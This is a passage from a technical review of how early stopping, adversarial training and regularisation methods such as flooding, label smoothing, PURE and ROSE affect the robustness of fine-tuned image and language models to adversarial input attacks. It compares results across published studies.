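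Training lengths are easier to compare in passes through the data than in steps, because one step covers a different share of the data in each experiment. The numbers of passes given below for BERT and the digit classifier are calculated from the published batch sizes.

| Experiment | Starting weights | Change | Steps | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Caltech-256 images | Pre-trained | Accuracy under attack peaks | About 400 | At most 3 |
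| Wang and Liu, lane changes | Pre-trained | F1 under attack falls from 84 to 81 | 4,500 to 7,000 | Between 0.4 and 9, depending on what an iteration was |
| Tu and colleagues, sentence pairs | Pre-trained | Accuracy on HANS stops rising | About 123,000 | About 10 |
| Humayun and colleagues, images of digits | Random | Accuracy under attack begins to rise | About 10,000 | About 2,000 |

A fine-tuned model might also become more robust after thousands of passes, so that its accuracy under attack would rise, fall and rise again. None of these experiments ran nearly long enough to test this. Few developers would pay for that much training anyway, so delayed robustness is a weak reason to fine-tune for a few extra epochs.

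Li and colleagues' experiment is the most similar of these to the lane-change study, since both attacked pre-trained models during ordinary fine-tuning and included LoRA. It makes the decline in robustness that Wang and Liu reported more believable, although images and traffic prompts are very different inputs. It also raises doubts about their choice to stop at 4,500 iterations. On the harder image datasets, robustness peaked when clean accuracy was about 10 points below its final level, while the lane-change model's F1 at 4,500 iterations was only 2 points below its F1 at 7,000. If the lane-change model follows a similar curve, its robustness had already peaked before 4,500 iterations, and an earlier checkpoint would be more robust but noticeably less accurate.

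## Early stopping when the model is trained on attacks

The strongest evidence that stopping early protects robustness comes from adversarial training, where an attack alters the inputs that the model learns from. Although the model trains on attacked inputs throughout, it can still lose robustness by memorising those particular inputs, and stopping early guards against this. Wang and Liu suspected a different problem, that their longer-trained model relied too heavily on fragile patterns in ordinary data.

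### Minimising the worst loss

Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is the attack. For each training example $x_i$, it finds the change $\delta_i$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that most increases the current model's loss $\ell$. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered examples. The attack has to start again at every step because the weights have changed.

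For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. If the log-odds of the right label are $w \cdot x$, the worst input shift of length $\epsilon$ lowers them by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. With log-odds of 2, $\lVert w\rVert = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the log-odds fall to 0.5 and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.47. Training can reduce this loss by raising $w \cdot x$ or by shrinking $\lVert w\rVert$.

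Deep networks have no such formula, so PGD approximates the maximum, on text usually by shifting the word embeddings. Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, took ten steps of length 1.25 and limited the total shift to a length of 5. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, one epoch took 17.7 minutes with attacks and 3.7 minutes without. FreeLB, a popular variant, saves time by also using the gradients from the attack steps to update the weights. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, restricted the attack to blends of the embeddings of a word's synonyms, which keeps the shifts closer to real substitutions.

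### Robust overfitting in image models

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* is the standard study of early stopping when the model is trained on attacks, though it used only image classifiers. In its main experiment, the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Error under attack (100% minus accuracy under attack) fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This combination, called robust overfitting, appeared on every dataset they tried. The table compares the most robust checkpoint with the final one.

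| Dataset | Error under attack, best checkpoint | Error under attack, end | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

Stopping early offers a much better trade-off when the model is trained on attacks than in ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, it lowers clean accuracy by half a point and raises accuracy under attack by 8.2 points, so the earlier checkpoint gets more answers right overall once attackers alter about 6% of inputs. For the image models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on Caltech-256 without attacks, attackers would have to alter about 40% of inputs before the earlier checkpoint did better.

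The ImageNet run is the closest of the four to fine-tuning, because the researchers took a published model that was already robust and trained it further at a low learning rate. Its error under attack started at 66.4%, fell to 62.7% and then rose to 85.5%. Clean error rose as well, so stopping early did not sacrifice clean accuracy. The final figures fluctuated from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of about 9 points under attack and 14 on clean images. The exact endpoints are therefore unreliable, but the 23-point rise in error under attack is well outside that range.

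Early stopping also erased the apparent lead of newer methods over plain PGD training. TRADES, which adds a term to the loss to balance accuracy against robustness, had a reported error under attack of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many in the field regarded as a substantial advance. With the same network and attack, plain PGD training stopped at its best checkpoint reached 42.3%. When the researchers ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Much of the advance had come from comparing a TRADES model stopped early with older models trained for too long. The same problem could affect any comparison of robust training methods that doesn't treat stopping the same way for every method.

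The results for these best checkpoints are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose them using the test set. To see what a developer could achieve without doing that, they held out 1,000 training images, attacked them throughout training, and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, that checkpoint had an error under attack of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint. Although 1,000 images is a small sample, the researchers tested every checkpoint on the same images, which makes the comparison less noisy.

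Other remedies did worse than early stopping when the researchers trained the same network to the end. With penalties on the size of the weights, the error under attack was 53–55%, even at the best setting. Masking a patch of each training image gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. The researchers clearly improved on early stopping alone only when they combined it with 500,000 additional images labelled by another model, which lowered the error to 40.2%.

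On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint came just after a sudden cut in the learning rate. Smoother schedules still led to overfitting, and their best checkpoints were not as good. With a faster, one-step form of adversarial training, a 50-epoch run in which the learning rate rose and then fell to zero ended with an error of 53.2%, compared with 53.7% for the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with the usual schedule. A short run of the right length can therefore replace early stopping, but someone has to find that length first.

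### Rising loss in language models

Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the same effect in text. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 for 100 epochs with three methods that attack the embeddings, FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, and measured the loss under a ten-step PGD attack. The loss on test sentences rose from the first epochs, without the initial dip seen in the image models. The loss on training sentences fell almost to zero within a few epochs.

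They then attacked the training sentences again from new random starting points. Models trained with FreeLB and TAVAT still got nearly 100% of them right, which suggests that they had memorised the attacked data. When the new attack took more than the ten steps used in training, accuracy dropped sharply even on these sentences.

As with clean data, the loss can rise without the model making more mistakes. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 attacked sentences right, giving the right label a probability of 0.9 on those and 0.2 on the other 20. Its average loss is 0.41. If further training makes the model more confident in all its predictions, and the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01, the loss rises to 0.93. The model still gets 80 right, but its calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right, is worse.

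Something like this may explain much of the rise in loss. Zhu and Rao do not say that accuracy under attack falls over the epochs. In their plots for FreeLB with moderate dropout, it stays between roughly 76% and 84% for the first nine epochs while the loss rises. Accuracy therefore did not collapse in those epochs as it did on ImageNet, though it may have fallen by a few points. A developer who stopped when the loss on attacked data began to rise would stop almost at once, and probably too soon. In the *ProTransformer* experiments, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler doubled over six epochs of training on altered texts.

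Zhu and Rao didn't test early stopping itself. They combined adversarial training with three kinds of regularisation, mostly using FreeLB and BERT:

- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. At shares of 10–40% the loss under attack still rose, and accuracy under attack got lower as the share grew. At 70–90% the loss fell over time, but only because the model had learned so little that its accuracy stayed low throughout.
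- Weight decay penalises large weights. No setting stopped the rise in loss. Weak penalties hardly affected accuracy under attack, and strong ones reduced it.
- Flooding keeps the training loss from settling below a chosen floor $b$ by replacing the loss $J_0$ with $|J_0 - b| + b$. If the floor is 0.1 and the loss drops to 0.04, the new loss is 0.16, so the next step pushes $J_0$ back up. With flooding, the loss on attacked test sentences stopped rising, and accuracy under PGD improved.

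Flooding seems to work by preventing the model from becoming certain of every attacked training example. It may not help against an attacker who replaces words. Zhu and Rao used TextFooler to attack BERT on SST-2 and a later model of the same family, DeBERTa, on AG News.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, with flooding | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under TextFooler, with flooding |
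|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | FreeLB | 92.3% | 92.7% | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| BERT | TAVAT | 92.7% | 93.6% | 14.6% | 11.2% |
| BERT | InfoBERT | 92.3% | 93.4% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| DeBERTa | FreeLB | 95.2% | 94.7% | 26.0% | 26.6% |
| DeBERTa | TAVAT | 91.9% | 93.6% | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| DeBERTa | InfoBERT | 93.9% | 94.9% | 27.5% | 29.5% |

Flooding helped in four of the six cases, but the two losses were larger than any of the gains, and the average change was −0.3 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. So a method that eliminated robust overfitting against attacks that shift embeddings made no overall difference against attacks that substitute synonyms. Stopping early might well have the same limitation if the developer uses an embedding attack to choose the checkpoint.

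### Twenty epochs or a hundred

Yang and Liu directly compared shorter and longer adversarial training on text. They adapted GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) to SST-2 with prefix-tuning, which keeps the language model fixed and trains a few extra vectors placed before the text at every layer. They used five attacks to test a model stopped after 20 epochs of adversarial training and one trained for 100.

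They did this for two variants of the training attack, one limiting how far each word's embedding can shift and the other limiting the shift of the whole text. Their tables are inconsistent about which 100-epoch results belong to which variant, so the figures below are averages over both.

| Test | No attacks in training, 100 epochs | Adversarial, 20 epochs | Adversarial, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
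| Clean accuracy | 92.5% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 16.6% | 33.4% | 30.6% |
| VIPER (characters that look alike) | 1.9% | 19.9% | 7.7% |
| SCPN (paraphrases) | 31.6% | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| TextBugger (misspellings and synonyms) | 8.8% | 28.2% | 26.3% |
| Universal triggers (the same words before every text) | 5.1% | 7.8% | 6.9% |

Stopping early gave better results against the first four attacks, and the gains against VIPER and SCPN are too large to be sampling error on 1,821 test sentences. The other gains are small enough that another training run might reverse them. Yang and Liu say robustness to universal triggers is slightly worse after 20 epochs, but this is true of only one variant, however the results are matched.

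Stopping at 20 epochs lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points, leaving the model less accurate on clean inputs than one trained without any attacks. Stopping then improves overall accuracy if attackers alter at least 22% of inputs with VIPER, or at least 55% with PWWS. This tradeoff is closer to the poor one in ordinary fine-tuning than to the one on CIFAR-10, where stopping lowered clean accuracy by half a point.

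Yang and Liu chose 20 epochs to roughly equalize computing time, not because robustness peaked there. Adversarial prefix-tuning takes about as long to run 20 epochs as ordinary prefix-tuning takes to run 100. Another stopping point might improve both clean accuracy and robustness. Which parameters they trained also mattered far more than when they stopped. When they updated all of GPT-2's weights in adversarial training and stopped after 3 epochs, clean accuracy was 93.6% and accuracy under the PWWS attack was 48.4%, well above either prefix-tuned model.

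A second experiment shows that the best stopping point depends on the attack. Yang and Liu used the PWWS attack to rewrite training sentences and added the altered versions to the training data.

| Test | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.2% | 86.8% | 91.2% |
| PWWS, the attack used in training | 48.1% | 55.1% | 56.6% |
| SCPN | 48.1% | 44.7% | 38.6% |
| VIPER | 42.1% | 35.0% | 23.0% |

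Accuracy under PWWS, the attack used in training, kept rising, while accuracy under VIPER fell by almost half. A developer who monitored only PWWS would have trained for all 100 epochs without noticing the drop. To detect it, the validation set must include at least one attack not used in training.

### Forgetting what pre-training taught

Dong and colleagues give a different reason why long adversarial training might do harm. They argue that pre-training gives a model general and fairly robust knowledge of language, and that adversarial fine-tuning overwrites more of it than ordinary fine-tuning does. Attacked texts look unlike the pre-training data, so the model's weights have to change more to fit them, and training usually takes several times as many steps. In their experiments on IMDB reviews, BERT's weights kept moving away from their pre-trained values throughout adversarial fine-tuning,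 and ended up further away when the training put more emphasis on robustness.

If this is right, stopping early should help by limiting how far the weights travel. But Dong and colleagues point out that distance between weights is only a rough guide to what a model has forgotten, since a small change to some weights can alter its behaviour a great deal. Their own method, RIFT, works on the model's internal features, the list of numbers that summarises a text:

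1. Take a batch of texts with the same label, and compute the pre-trained model's features for each.
2. Attack each text, and compute the features that the model in training gives the altered version.
3. Reward the model if its features for an altered text match the pre-trained features of the same text better than those of the other texts in the batch.

Comparing only texts with the same label matters because the model must separate the two labels, and rewarding it for keeping all texts distinct could interfere with that.

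On IMDB, RIFT raised BERT's accuracy from 74.8% to 77.2% under a genetic attack, which evolves synonym substitutions over successive generations, and from 68.3% to 70.1% under PWWS. On SNLI, a dataset for predicting whether one sentence follows from another, the gains were 1.8 and 1.4 points. Dong and colleagues stopped every method at the checkpoint with the best accuracy under attack, so these gains are in addition to any from early stopping. Stopping evidently hadn't preserved everything useful from pre-training. They didn't report results without early stopping, so its separate effect is unknown.

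RIFT lowered BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB to 78.3%, from 93.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, but raised its accuracy under the genetic attack from 38.1% to 77.2%. The robust model is therefore more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than about 27% of reviews. The selection rule ignored clean accuracy, which may have made the loss larger. But the loss was small for the Arabic classifiers that Alajmi and colleagues trained on attacks in 2026, and in Zhu and Rao's experiments clean accuracy mostly rose slightly.

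### Stopping only the adversarial part

A developer can also stop the attacks early and let the rest of training run its full course. Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, did this with BERT. A "ticket" is a smaller network inside the full one that trains well on its own, and an early-bird ticket is one that researchers can identify near the start of training. Their method has four steps:

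1. Give every attention head and every intermediate unit in BERT an importance score, and train the scores together with the weights on attacked embeddings. A penalty pushes unneeded scores towards zero.
2. Every twentieth of an epoch, list the parts that have the lowest scores. Stop when the list has barely changed for five checks in a row.
3. Remove those parts, about a sixth of the heads and 20–40% of the units.
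4. Reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tune in the ordinary way for ten epochs, with no attacks.

The list settled after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs, so the whole procedure was 7 to 13 times as fast as PGD training. On IMDB, the resulting models got 63.8% right under the TextFooler attack, compared with 11.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35.0% after FreeLB. On AG News, the three figures were 41.0%, 28.6% and 34.8%. On SST-2, FreeLB's 29.4% was slightly higher than these models' 28.8%. Clean accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning on all three datasets.

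The attacks in the first step were essential. When Xi and colleagues chose which parts to remove without using attacks, accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler fell to 6.4%, about the same as when they removed parts at random. The pre-trained weights mattered at least as much, since the same smaller network got nothing right under attack when it started from random weights.

"Early" refers only to the search here. The final model went through ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning and was still fairly robust afterwards, which counts against the idea that long ordinary fine-tuning always destroys robustness. Xi and colleagues didn't attack it at intermediate checkpoints, so it might have been more robust after two or three epochs. They also trained the competing methods for a fixed ten epochs. Given the TRADES result, it would be worth checking how much of the model's lead remains when each competing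 method stops at its best checkpoint.

### When the model learns the task late

All of this assumes that the model learns the task fairly soon. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can delay that learning for dozens of epochs. They studied image models that were pre-trained without attacks, like nearly all the pre-trained models that developers can download.

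In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on clean validation images rose from the first epoch. When the model was trained on attacks of size 4/255, this accuracy took about 10 epochs to exceed 5% on Caltech-256, about 25 on a set of car models, and more than 30 on a set of aircraft types. Longer delays correlated with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%. A developer who stopped training after five epochs without progress would probably have stopped the car classifier about 20 epochs before it started to learn.

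Their remedy is to raise the strength of the training attack gradually. If $\epsilon_g$ is the target strength, the strength at epoch $t$ is

$$\epsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < t_1 \\ \epsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-t_1}{t_2-t_1} & t_1 \le t \le t_2 \\ \epsilon_g & t > t_2. \end{cases}$$

The model first learns the task without attacks, then trains on increasingly strong attacks, and finishes with attacks at full strength. As a hypothetical example, if the attacks began at epoch 10 and grew steadily to a full strength of 4/255 at epoch 30, their strength at epoch 20 would be 2/255. The table gives results for a Swin transformer, one of the paper's six models.

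| Dataset | Clean, fixed strength | Clean, rising strength | Attacked, fixed strength | Attacked, rising strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% | 73.8% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Cars | 60.2% | 84.7% | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 72.3% | 82.3% | 41.9% | 41.6% |
| Caltech-256 | 80.0% | 85.4% | 57.2% | 56.4% |
| Dogs | 61.9% | 72.7% | 26.9% | 24.3% |

The schedule greatly improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under the full-strength attack on the aircraft and cars datasets, where training at a fixed strength had gone badly. On the other three datasets, it raised clean accuracy by 5 to 11 points and slightly lowered accuracy under the full-strength attack. Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to average accuracy over all attack strengths from zero to the target, and by that measure the schedule was better than fixed-strength training on all five datasets.

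Text models can stall in a similar way. Yang and Liu also tried prefix-tuning with a loss that penalises differences between the model's predictions for the original and the attacked text. The model's accuracy on clean validation sentences was zero for the first 15 epochs, reached about 27% at epoch 17, and was back at zero by epoch 19. With a heavier penalty, it stayed at zero for all 20 epochs. Guessing between two labels would score 50%, so the model was presumably producing words that weren't labels. Dong and colleagues didn't have this problem with the same form of loss and an even heavier penalty, but they updated all of BERT's weights. Yang and Liu suspect that the small number of trainable parameters in a prefix makes the optimisation harder.

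With a rising schedule, stopping before $t_1$ gives a model that has had only ordinary fine-tuning, without attacks, and stopping between $t_1$ and $t_2$ gives one whose training has included only weak attacks. Clean accuracy may look excellent in both cases. Anyone who combines early stopping with a rising schedule should therefore wait until the attack reaches full strength before comparing checkpoints, and should score them under attack as well as on clean data.

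## Other ways of restraining fine-tuning, compared with stopping early

Wang and Liu recommended regularisation in general for their lane-change model, but early stopping was the only kind they tried. If their longer-trained model lost robustness because it had fitted its data too closely, other ways of restraining training should help too, and some might lose less accuracy than early stopping does. On text, the results depend heavily on the method. Flooding, the method most similar to early stopping, has mostly failed in independent tests. Several other methods gained far more robustness per point of accuracy lost than early stopping did in the lane-change study, but researchers have rarely, if ever, compared them with a well-chosen earlier checkpoint.

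### Holding the training loss above a floor

Zhu and Rao combined flooding with adversarial training, but developers can also use it in ordinary fine-tuning. Flooding replaces the loss $J$ with $|J - b| + b$, so training pushes the loss back up whenever it drops below the floor $b$. A floor of 0.05 corresponds to giving the right label a probability of about 95%, because $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$.

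Like early stopping, flooding keeps the training loss from reaching zero. But early stopping freezes the weights, while flooding keeps changing them for as long as training runs, so a flooded model can drift a long way from its pre-trained weights. Flooding can therefore help test why early stopping might work. It should prevent the harm from long fine-tuning if that harm comes from a training loss near zero, but it may not help at all if the harm comes from moving too far from the pre-trained weights.

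Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, argue that the drifting is itself useful. A step down and then a step up on the same loss nearly cancel out. With learning rate $\epsilon$ and gradient $g$, what remains is approximately

$$\theta_{n+1} \approx \theta_{n-1} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla \lVert g(\theta_{n-1}) \rVert^2 ,$$

which moves the weights $\theta$ towards places where the gradient is small and the loss surface is flat. Flat surfaces tend to go with robustness.

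For a single weight $\theta$ with loss $J = \tfrac12 h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, an ordinary step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\epsilon h$, and a step down followed by a step up multiplies it by $1-\epsilon^2h^2$. If $\epsilon h = 0.1$, the ordinary step shrinks the weight by 10% and the pair shrinks it by 1%. With a tenth of the curvature, the figures are 1% and 0.01%. Flooding therefore acts slowly, and mainly on the directions with the highest curvature. The derivation also assumes that both steps use the same data, but in practice they use different batches. The difference between the two gradients adds a random movement proportional to $\epsilon$, which could easily be larger than the $\epsilon^2$ term.

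### Does flooding alone make BERT more robust?

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for ten epochs and attacked the final model. On SST-2, flooding raised accuracy under TextFooler from 10.8% to 26.4%. Flooding-X, which uses a new rule for choosing the floor, raised it to 34.9%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 92.7% to 93.4% with flooding and 93.1% with Flooding-X. On four other datasets, Flooding-X raised accuracy under TextFooler by 13 to 23 points without lowering clean accuracy on any of them.

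The new rule looks for the moment when overfitting begins. It computes gradients on different batches, separated by label, and measures the cosine of the angle between them. If the average is positive, a step that helps one batch tends to help the others, and if it is negative, the model is fitting some batches at the expense of others. The floor is the training loss around the point where the average changes sign. (The paper is inconsistent about the direction. Its definition makes a negative value the warning sign, but its discussion of actual runs describes a change from negative to positive.)

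A developer could just as well stop training at that point. Liu and colleagues don't report how robust BERT was then, so their results can't show that flooding is better than stopping.

They also tracked BERT's accuracy under attack over the epochs on SST-2, so some of the evidence on text classifiers goes beyond before-and-after comparisons. The flooded model was about as robust at epoch 5 as the ordinary one was at epoch 10, and the flooded model's robustness rose steeply from epoch 7. They describe flooding as improving robustness earlier than ordinary fine-tuning does, which suggests that the ordinary model's robustness also grew, but later. If so, stopping early would have made BERT less robust on this task. This result comes from one model on one dataset, but it points in the opposite direction from the experiments on pre-trained image models.

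Zhu and Rao could not reproduce the benefit of flooding, though they used the same model, task and attack as the original paper and took their loss floors from it. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) later compared eleven training methods, including Flooding-X, and also found no benefit from it on SST-2.

| Study | SST-2 sentences attacked | Accuracy under TextFooler, plain | Accuracy under TextFooler, with flooding |
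|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 1,800 | 10.8% | 26.4%; 34.9% with Flooding-X |
| Zhu and Rao | 872 | 7.00% | 4.93%, 7.49% and 4.13% at floors of 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05 |
| Wang and colleagues | About 1,800 | 6.32% | 4.12% with Flooding-X |

The attack settings probably don't explain the disagreement. All three groups ran TextFooler from the same software library, TextAttack, and their plain models ended up within five points of each other. Zhu and Rao cut sentences to 40 words or word pieces, but this should hardly matter because the average sentence in SST-2 has fewer than 20 words. Chance variation from the choice of test sentences is also too small to explain the disagreement. With 872 sentences, the standard error is about 0.9 points at 7%, while the largest gain in dispute is 24 points.

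Sensitivity to the floor is a more plausible explanation. Liu and colleagues warn that slight changes to the floor make a large difference, and their own results illustrate this. For plain flooding, they tried floors in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result. Unless the search range was too narrow, one of those floors was within 0.005 of the floor Flooding-X used, yet the two results differ by 8.5 points. Either robustness depends on the floor to the third decimal place, or it varies a lot from run to run. Zhu and Rao tried only three floors, once each, so they could have missed a narrow range of floors that works well.

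Training length might matter too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for four epochs, and the steep rise that Liu and colleagues describe began at epoch 7. But Wang and colleagues say they used each competing method's original settings, which would mean ten epochs for Flooding-X, so it isn't clear whether their run ended too soon.

Wang and colleagues found that Flooding-X was less robust to TextFooler than plain fine-tuning on four of six datasets and more robust on the other two. One of those two was MRPC, a small set of sentence pairs, where accuracy under attack rose from 2.3% to 5.0%. Liu and colleagues also found a gain on MRPC, from 6.4% to 19.9%, and suggest that flooding works better on small datasets because models memorise them more easily. There may be a real effect on small datasets, but on SST-2 two independent groups found nothing close to the gain first reported. Flooding alone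 isn't a dependable defence, which counts against the idea that early stopping works simply by keeping the training loss above zero.

### Softer labels and altered representations

Label smoothing restrains the model's confidence more directly than stopping early does. With smoothing of 0.1 and two labels, the target probability is 0.95 for the right label, instead of 1, and 0.05 for the other. The loss on an example is lowest, at 0.199, when the model gives exactly those probabilities, and rises to 0.240 if the model becomes 99% certain of the right label.

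Flooding allows more variation between examples than label smoothing does, because it controls only the average loss on a batch. A model that gives the right label a probability of 99.9% on one sentence and 90.6% on another has an average loss of 0.05, so a floor of 0.05 would not change either probability. Label smoothing would push the first probability down and the second up. Wang and colleagues tested adversarial label smoothing, a variant that adapts the targets to account for attacks.

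Their own method, PURE, changes how the model represents a sentence. BERT's last layer produces a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and these lists form the rows of a matrix $X$. PURE finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for most of the size of these rows and removes it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^\top .$$

PURE removes the most dominant direction from the values of a sentence's tokens, then combines the tokens using a form of attention that has no trainable weights. For example, if three tokens have the values (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0), the dominant direction is the first coordinate, which all three share, and removing it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). The developer fine-tunes the whole model in the ordinary way, without training it on attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that attackers exploit the dominant directions, so removing the largest one makes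 small changes to the input less damaging.

The table gives their results for BERT on SST-2, with FreeLB as an example of adversarial training.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.09% | 6.32% | 30.37% | 13.78% |
| FreeLB | 92.15% | 10.76% | 36.63% | 20.92% |
| Flooding-X | 91.76% | 4.12% | 27.62% | 12.63% |
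| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.32% | 18.07% | 42.39% | 22.19% |
| PURE | 90.88% | 30.37% | 47.17% | 36.02% |

FreeLB raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler on all six datasets, although its gain in clean accuracy on SST-2 is too small to be meaningful. Adversarial label smoothing made BERT more robust to TextFooler on every dataset but usually lowered clean accuracy, by up to about a point. PURE was much more robust than either on SST-2. Its loss in clean accuracy ranged from zero on one set of film reviews to 3.5 points on a set of customer reviews.

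On SST-2, adversarial label smoothing gets more answers right than plain fine-tuning once attackers use TextFooler on about 6% of inputs, and PURE does so at about 5%. Stopping early did better than full fine-tuning only once about 40% of inputs were attacked, both in the lane-change study and for image models on Caltech-256. The tasks and attacks differ, so these figures don't rank the methods, but they show that large gains in robustness are possible with little loss of accuracy.

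Some of PURE's advantage comes from randomness. To save computation, it estimates the dominant direction with a method that uses random numbers. When Wang and colleagues computed the direction exactly, accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 fell from 30.4% to 24.5%, and on MRPC it fell from 17.2% to 3.9%. Randomness can hinder an attacker's search without making the underlying model much more stable. (The paper also gives two figures for PURE's clean accuracy on SST-2, 90.88% and 91.76%, so the true cost there could be smaller than the table implies.)

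PURE also worked less well on Qwen2.5, a newer kind of model that generates text one token at a time. Accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%, accuracy under PWWS did not change, and clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.4%. Removing three directions instead of one raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2% with almost the same clean accuracy, but removing five raised it only to 13.7% and reduced clean accuracy to 87.6%. All the models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about how PURE would affect a 13-billion-parameter lane-change predictor.

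### Updating only some of the weights

A developer can also limit which weights change instead of how long they change. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *ROSE*, make this choice afresh at every training step:

1. Run the same input through the model twice. Because of dropout, the two sets of output probabilities differ slightly.
2. Measure the difference between the two outputs, and calculate how strongly each weight affects it.
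3. Rank the weights by this sensitivity, and keep only the least sensitive share, say 60%.
4. Update those weights using the ordinary classification loss, and leave the others as they are for this step.

The idea is that a weight whose effect changes a lot under a little internal noise is probably encoding a superficial pattern. A second version of ROSE compares each weight's current gradient with its recent average, aiming to block abrupt updates. The published risk score is $|(1-\beta_1)\,|g|/|m| - 1|$, where $g$ is the current gradient and $m$ is the recent average. With $\beta_1$ at its usual value of 0.9, the score is lowest when the current gradient is ten times the average, which is odd because such an update is not steady. A third version combines the two.

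Jiang and colleagues tested the methods on two sizes of RoBERTa, with five random seeds for each result. They measured robustness on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial examples checked by people. The table gives averages over four tasks, calculated from their published scores. R-Drop penalises differences between the model's outputs in two dropout runs, but updates every weight. Child-Tuning updates only the weights estimated to be most informative for the task.

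| Method | Base model, clean | Base model, AdvGLUE | Large model, clean | Large model, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 89.2% | 24.8% | 92.2% | 55.4% |
| R-Drop | 90.1% | 31.4% | 92.4% | 55.2% |
| Child-Tuning | 88.4% | 22.6% | 92.0% | 53.7% |
| FreeLB | 89.6% | 37.1% | 92.7% | 59.2% |
| ROSE (combined version) | 88.9% | 41.1% | 91.9% | 64.3% |

ROSE and Child-Tuning both update only some of the weights, but ROSE improved robustness in both the base and large models, while Child-Tuning slightly reduced it. So limiting which weights change isn't enough to improve robustness, and the choice of weights matters. R-Drop raised both clean accuracy and robustness on all four tasks in the base model, but it didn't improve robustness on average in the large model.

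Moving from the base model to the large one improved robustness more than any of these methods did. With plain fine-tuning, the gain was 31 points. Wang and Liu's suggestion that larger models are more susceptible to attack does not hold here. But AdvGLUE uses the same examples for every model rather than searching for each model's weaknesses, so a large model may score better on it than it would against a fresh attack.

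ROSE's lead may also come partly from tuning. Jiang and colleagues searched over ten learning rates and nine thresholds, and they report results on development sets, which developers normally use to make such choices. The combined version's results also depend on how its two parts are weighted. With equal weights, the base model averaged 65.0% over clean and adversarial data, but with a 30/70 split it averaged 58.4%, close to the 57.0% from plain fine-tuning.

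### Varying the input during training

Two studies from 2026 made the training inputs more varied without changing the loss or the choice of weights. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, changed how the text is split into tokens. A language model normally splits a given text the same way every time. If its vocabulary contains "revolution", the word becomes one token, although it could also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Steger, Li and colleagues instead split each training question in ten random ways when they fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters using LoRA.

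The model trained with standard splitting got 94.0% of normally split test questions right. Models trained with random splitting got between 92.8% and 96.2% right, depending on the method, so random splitting did not consistently reduce accuracy on normal inputs. When an attacker searched for the most damaging way to split each question, the standard model's accuracy fell to 6.1%, while a model trained on splits drawn evenly from all those with a given number of pieces still got 69.6% right.

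The attack changes no words, and someone who can only type text into a model usually can't control how it is split. The result is therefore weak evidence about robustness to synonym attacks or false sensor readings. The task may also favour the method, because the questions are about the letters inside words, which could be easier for a model that has seen words in smaller pieces. Random splitting might reduce accuracy somewhat on a task such as judging film reviews.

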